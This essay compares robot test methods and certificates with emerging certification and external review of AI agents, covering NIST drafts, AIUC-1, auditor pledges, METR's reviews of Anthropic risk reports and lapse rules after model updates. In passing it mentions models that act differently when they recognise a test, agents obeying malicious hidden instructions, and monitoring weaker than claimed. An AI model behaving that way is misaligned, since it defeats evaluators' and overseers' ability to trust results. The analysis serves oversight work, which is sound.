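| A competent laboratory | Staff who build the stairs correctly and apply the fault rules | The laboratory, often checked by an accreditation body |
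| A certificate | A signed statement that this model of robot met the threshold | A certification body |

Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. A competent laboratory can report that a robot failed, and a genuine certificate means little if the threshold was too low.

The response-robot standards supply only the test method, and NIST leaves it to each user community to decide what a robot must achieve. The 80/80 rule determines how many repetitions are needed to show that a robot can handle one setting of the apparatus, but not which setting a squad should require, such as how steep the stairs should be. NIST also reports that dozens of sites around the world have copied the tests, which shows that people can build the apparatus but not that every site scores the results correctly.

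Leaving out a threshold makes sense when missions differ so much. A single national pass mark for stairs would be irrelevant to a squad that works in car parks and perhaps too low for one that searches blocks of flats. But every buyer then has to work out its own requirements.

### How buyers managed without certificates

Buyers have nevertheless used the tests to specify more than $60 million worth of robots. NIST's guide explains how the results can also help a squad justify its choice of robot, especially when it wants to buy from one supplier without competitive bidding.

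The squad sets a target and a minimum for each test. If several robots perform at about the same acceptable level, NIST suggests making that level the minimum and using other tests to choose among them. This keeps buyers from demanding something that no robot can do. It also ties the minimum to what is on the market, so NIST adds that the squad must find that level acceptable. If most robots can't climb stairs steeper than 35°, a squad that regularly faces 45° stairs gains nothing by lowering its minimum to match.

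The tests don't cover price. In some purchases, buyers accounted for it by naming a sum, such as $100,000, and asking each developer what it would deliver for that money. One developer might offer two robot bases, an arm and a fibre-optic cable, while another might offer only a basic robot with a weak radio. Someone buying an AI agent could likewise set a monthly budget and compare how many tasks each agent completes within it.

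In the acceptance test on delivery, the robot should reach at least 80% of its original score. This test does part of what a product certificate does, because it can catch a factory that ships a worse robot than the one it entered for testing.

#### Ranking operators

More than 250 bomb technicians have used the ground-robot tests for training. NIST suggests bands that user communities could eventually use to certify operators, based on the rate at which the developer's expert completes the same tasks:

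| Band | Share of the expert's rate |
|---|---|
| Novice | 0–39% |
| Proficient | 40–79% |
| Expert | 80–100% |

These bands are examples, and each community can set its own threshold for deployment. A technician's band depends heavily on how many tasks the developer's expert completes. A technician who completes 12 tasks in ten minutes counts as proficient on a robot whose expert completes 20, but as an expert on a robot whose expert completes only 14.

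A technician's band can also change even if their performance stays the same. A technician who completes 16 tasks to the expert's 20 is exactly at the 80% boundary. If the developer finds a better driver who completes 21, the technician falls to 76% and loses the expert label. A community that wanted a stable credential could fix the reference rate for several years. Evaluators who grade agents relative to the best current agent would run into the same problem sooner.

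### What other certificates cover

NIST's tests for drones show how another organisation can build a credential on a test method. In the camera test, described in NIST's 2021 slides on aerial tests, the pilot takes off, hovers over a stand and points the camera at four panels at three distances. The panels show nested rings, 100 in total, each with a gap, and the pilot reports which way every gap faces. If the pilot gets one wrong, the administrator strikes out the whole line, which discourages guessing. The scoring form has no pass mark.

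The Airborne Public Safety Association, an American group for police and fire aviation units, runs a flight evaluation for drone pilots based on NIST's tests. The evaluation adds a required standard and an examiner, which the form lacks. By contrast, the US Federal Aviation Administration's certificate for commercial drone pilots normally requires a knowledge test but no flight test. Pilots must complete refresher training every 24 months to keep flying under it.

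Laboratories can seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Assessors check that staff are trained and impartial, that equipment is calibrated, and that the laboratory has validated its methods and evaluated their uncertainty. The laboratory must also compare its results with those of other laboratories where possible. Accreditation covers only a stated list of tests, so being accredited to test the strength of concrete is not evidence that a laboratory can score a robot on stairs. Nor does accreditation mean that the products a laboratory tests are good.

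Industrial robots can get a safety certificate. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation, including its guards, tools and controls. ISO writes the standard but doesn't certify anyone. A manufacturer may declare conformity itself or pay a certification body to examine the design. An arm that meets ISO 10218 may still miss its target by more than a buyer can accept, because the tests for precision are in a separate standard, ISO 9283.

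The robot standard's two-part structure is useful for thinking about agents. A safe arm becomes dangerous if a factory attaches a blade and leaves out the fence, so a certificate for the arm can't cover the installation. Similarly, a model that behaves well in a chat window may do damage once a company connects it to a payment system, so certifying the model wouldn't certify the agent. This comparison is an inference from the robot standard.

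| Credential | What it covers | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Response-robot test result | One configuration at one apparatus setting | No fixed date; a changed configuration needs new results |
| Operator proficiency band | One person's speed on one model of robot | No date set; NIST calls the skill "very perishable" and suggests periodic tests |
| Laboratory accreditation | Competence in the listed tests | Reassessment at least every five years, with checks in between |
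| Robot safety certificate | The design that the certifier examined | On the date stated, if any; design changes may need a new examination |

The expiry rule for each credential depends on how the operator or robot it covers changes. Operators forget, so they need retesting even if the robot stays the same. A steel arm changes little until an engineer modifies it, so its credential can last until then.

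### What exists for agents in late 2026

The closest official document on testing for agents is NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for benchmark evaluations. NIST released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft is for technical staff at companies that develop or use AI and at outside evaluators, and it covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. It doesn't set a score that an agent must reach. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation goal and expects to write guidance on other kinds of evaluation. In July, the best-practice guide from NAAIMES, the international network of AI institutes, still linked to this initial draft.

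NIST said it didn't plan to publish the comments, but some organisations have published their own. The repeated runs that the Princeton researchers requested would improve the test method. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), from a little-known group called The Box Commons, is about how the results are used. It points out that credentialing schemes, regulators and insurers increasingly use evaluation results, and asks NIST to address evaluation for certification and to consider readers without technical training. This is a fair request, because a certifier has to turn an uncertain score into a yes or a no, while a developer comparing two versions of an agent can tolerate the uncertainty.

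NIST is also starting to run shared tests. Its AI Technology Evaluation is a voluntary programme that gives models data they haven't seen and scores them all the same way (Defense One, 2026). The first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme doesn't yet cover agents that act over many steps.

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are also writing standards for AI testing, the 42119 series. One part adapts general software-testing practice to AI systems. A company can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, but that certificate covers its management system, such as how it assigns responsibility and handles risks, so two certified companies could sell agents of very different quality.

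#### A commercial certificate

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for agents themselves. It comes from AIUC, which arc42's *AIUC-1* describes as a single small company running a commercial initiative. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that contributes to the standard, says other contributors include Stanford, MIT and Google Cloud. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

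Fin, which sells customer-service agents, says on its page *AIUC-1 Certification* that certification usually takes 4 to 10 weeks. The certificate is valid for 12 months, provided the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months. The tests look for problems such as invented answers, leaks of private data, unsafe tool use and obedience to malicious instructions hidden in a document.

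AIUC does several jobs that the table at the start of this section lists separately. The Cloud Security Alliance says AIUC helps the company close gaps in its policies and technology, then runs the technical tests. Sensiba, an audit firm, says the auditor assesses the evidence and sends its report to AIUC, which issues the certificate.

The separate auditor is a safeguard, but AIUC still has a conflict of interest. It helps to fix the agent, tests the repaired agent and decides whether to certify it, and it has a commercial interest in satisfied customers. ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for product certifiers, forbids certifiers from consulting for the clients they certify, because they would be judging their own advice. AIUC could reduce the conflict by having one organisation advise and another test. Buyers could also ask for the number of runs, the failures and the exact version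 tested, because a second laboratory needs these to check the result.

### Auditors before standards

Six companies have promised to bring in outsiders by the end of the year. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX met the White House's AI task force on 3 December 2026 and agreed to these dates:

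| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The controls are meant to monitor the alignment of models in critical areas and keep them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

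The companies will hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, which is unusual. A fire service, for example, would normally choose a test and a pass mark before hiring a laboratory. Starting early may help if the auditors point out controls that nobody could check. But if they help write the standards, they will later be auditing their own work.

The standards will also be internal. Unless the companies agree on common standards, an auditor could approve one company for meeting a rule that another company's auditor never considered. The public would then know that both companies had passed, but not whether they had met the same standards.

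### What could METR confirm?

METR's recent work at Anthropic shows what outside reviewers can do before common standards exist. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. The argument in its section on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) rests on eight claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely", and some of the supporting claims use the phrase "somewhat unlikely". Reviewers can't check "somewhat unlikely" against a count, the way a laboratory can check whether a robot succeeded 27 times out of 30.

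Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers working from a document alone can judge whether its evidence supports its conclusions, but they can't confirm that the evidence is complete or that the company's monitoring works as described.

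The reviewers could not confirm that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to conclude that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think. A certificate that recorded only "risk: low" would have omitted both findings and the reason for the verdict. That reason matters because it might not hold for a more capable model.

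Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it. It did neither, and METR's conclusions stayed the same after Anthropic's feedback. Even so, readers can more easily trust a favourable review if the company couldn't have stopped an unfavourable one.

#### More access, less public evidence

Anthropic has since given outside evaluators more access. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that on 15 October the company announced it would give six METR staff almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team. They also got company hardware and workspace, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

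METR then used extensive private data to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two organisations looked at much the same evidence and could still differ on whether a model had crossed the threshold, so a threshold needs to be precise as well as public.

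Readers can't fully judge this disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still share its main conclusions and describe what was missing. The October reviewers had seen much less evidence, but nothing was cut from what they wrote.

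An AI company's training methods are trade secrets, so an evaluator may have to choose between seeing evidence and being able to publish it. Robot testers seldom face that choice, because a ramp's dimensions aren't secret. One possible compromise is to let a second evaluator see the redacted evidence under the same terms and reach its own conclusion before seeing the first evaluator's. Whether the two agreed would give the public some evidence of how reliable the judgement is, even if neither could publish what it saw. This suggestion is an inference from interlaboratory studies, and METR and Anthropic haven't proposed it in these reports.

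### Should agents be certified now?

One practical reason to start certifying agents now is that companies are already putting them to work, and a small firm can't run thousands of tests before choosing one. Without a certificate, it will probably rely on advertising or a leaderboard. Robot buyers didn't wait for a finished set of standards, and the Pentagon used many unfinished tests when it chose its throwable robots.

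Certification also forces someone to write down which agent, model and tools the certificate covers, because an auditor has to know. A developer that has to repeat the tests every three months may notice a problem it would otherwise miss. If certification is delayed, insurers and regulators may start treating benchmark scores as certificates, even though nobody designed them for that.

Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, is sceptical about moving straight to verification. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that the field lacks settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies' claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She thinks outside investigators should first produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that companies can copy each other's safety measures and outside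 scientists can check the investigators' judgement.

She applies this to her own work too. METR's report on an incident involving Hugging Face included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code, so readers could follow the reasoning but couldn't rerun the analysis exactly.

Another reason to wait is that no full interlaboratory study has measured how closely laboratories agree on agent tests. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in real use. A certifier that sets a threshold now may therefore be rewarding luck, or good behaviour that appears only during tests. Once companies have paid for the certificate, they will have a reason to resist a stricter one.

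The strength of these objections depends on what the certificate claims. A competent laboratory could today check the claim "This version completed at least 27 of 30 date-fixing tasks under the published conditions," but not the claim "This agent is safe." Cotra's argument is about loss of control and is much weaker against a narrow certificate for routine work. But a customer who sees a badge on a website may not read what the certificate covers, and the seller has little reason to point it out.

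A sensible start would be to certify narrow claims about ordinary performance and print the result, the configuration and the number of runs on the certificate. For catastrophic risks, published investigations that state their uncertainties are more useful than a pass or fail.

### When the model changes a month later

If a customer-service agent is certified on 1 January 2027, and on 1 February its developer replaces the underlying model but keeps the agent's name, tools and instructions, whether the certificate is still valid depends on the rule for when it lapses.

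| Rule | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Valid for 12 months | The certificate covers the new model until the end of the year | Nobody has to test the new model for 11 months |
| Valid for 12 months, with quarterly tests | Someone tests the new model by 1 April | It may work untested for two months |
| Lapses after any change | The certificate ends on 1 February | The developer has to start again after every small update |
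| Lapses after a change unless the agent passes a retest | The developer tests the new model before releasing it | A short retest can miss rare failures |

If the agent handles 1,000 requests a day and the update raises its rate of serious errors from 0.1% to 1%, it will make about 530 extra serious errors in the 59 days before the April test.

Ending the certificate after any change avoids this, but it may be unworkable. If certification takes 4 to 10 weeks and the developer updates the model every month, the tested version will be replaced before the certificate arrives or soon after. Developers would then either leave known faults unfixed to keep the certificate or stop applying for one.

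A retest before release is the best of these rules because a new model doesn't affect much of what a certification covers. The company's complaints procedure is the same on 1 February as it was in January, so an annual audit is enough for that. The agent's test results apply only to the configuration tested and should expire when it changes. NIST runs a sample of tests when a robot returns with an improvement, which is a good precedent, although ASTM's exemption for subtle software changes would have allowed this update without any test.

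A short retest can catch a large drop in ordinary performance. Suppose the agent must succeed in at least 27 of 30 runs to pass. If the update cut its success rate to 70%, the agent would pass less than 1% of the time. But if the rate of serious errors rose to 1%, 30 runs would have a 74% chance of showing none. Before releasing an agent that can issue refunds or delete records, the developer would need to do hundreds of runs or limit what the agent can do without approval.

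Checks on the agent's real work could help between tests. NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* describes one kind that NIST is developing. The probes check each citation in an agent's report against its source to see whether the source supports the claim, whether the agent has left out part of the source's message, and whether the evidence is strong enough. The results go into a record that an auditor could read. The probes are still research tools, and they check citations rather than actions such as refunds. Still, a sudden rise in unsupported claims after 1 February would be a reason to suspend the certificate.

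All of this assumes that the developer knows when the model changes. If the model comes from another company that may update it without notice, the certificate should require a fixed version or regular checks for changes. A developer that can offer neither can still have its agent tested, but it should get a dated result instead of a certificate that covers future performance.
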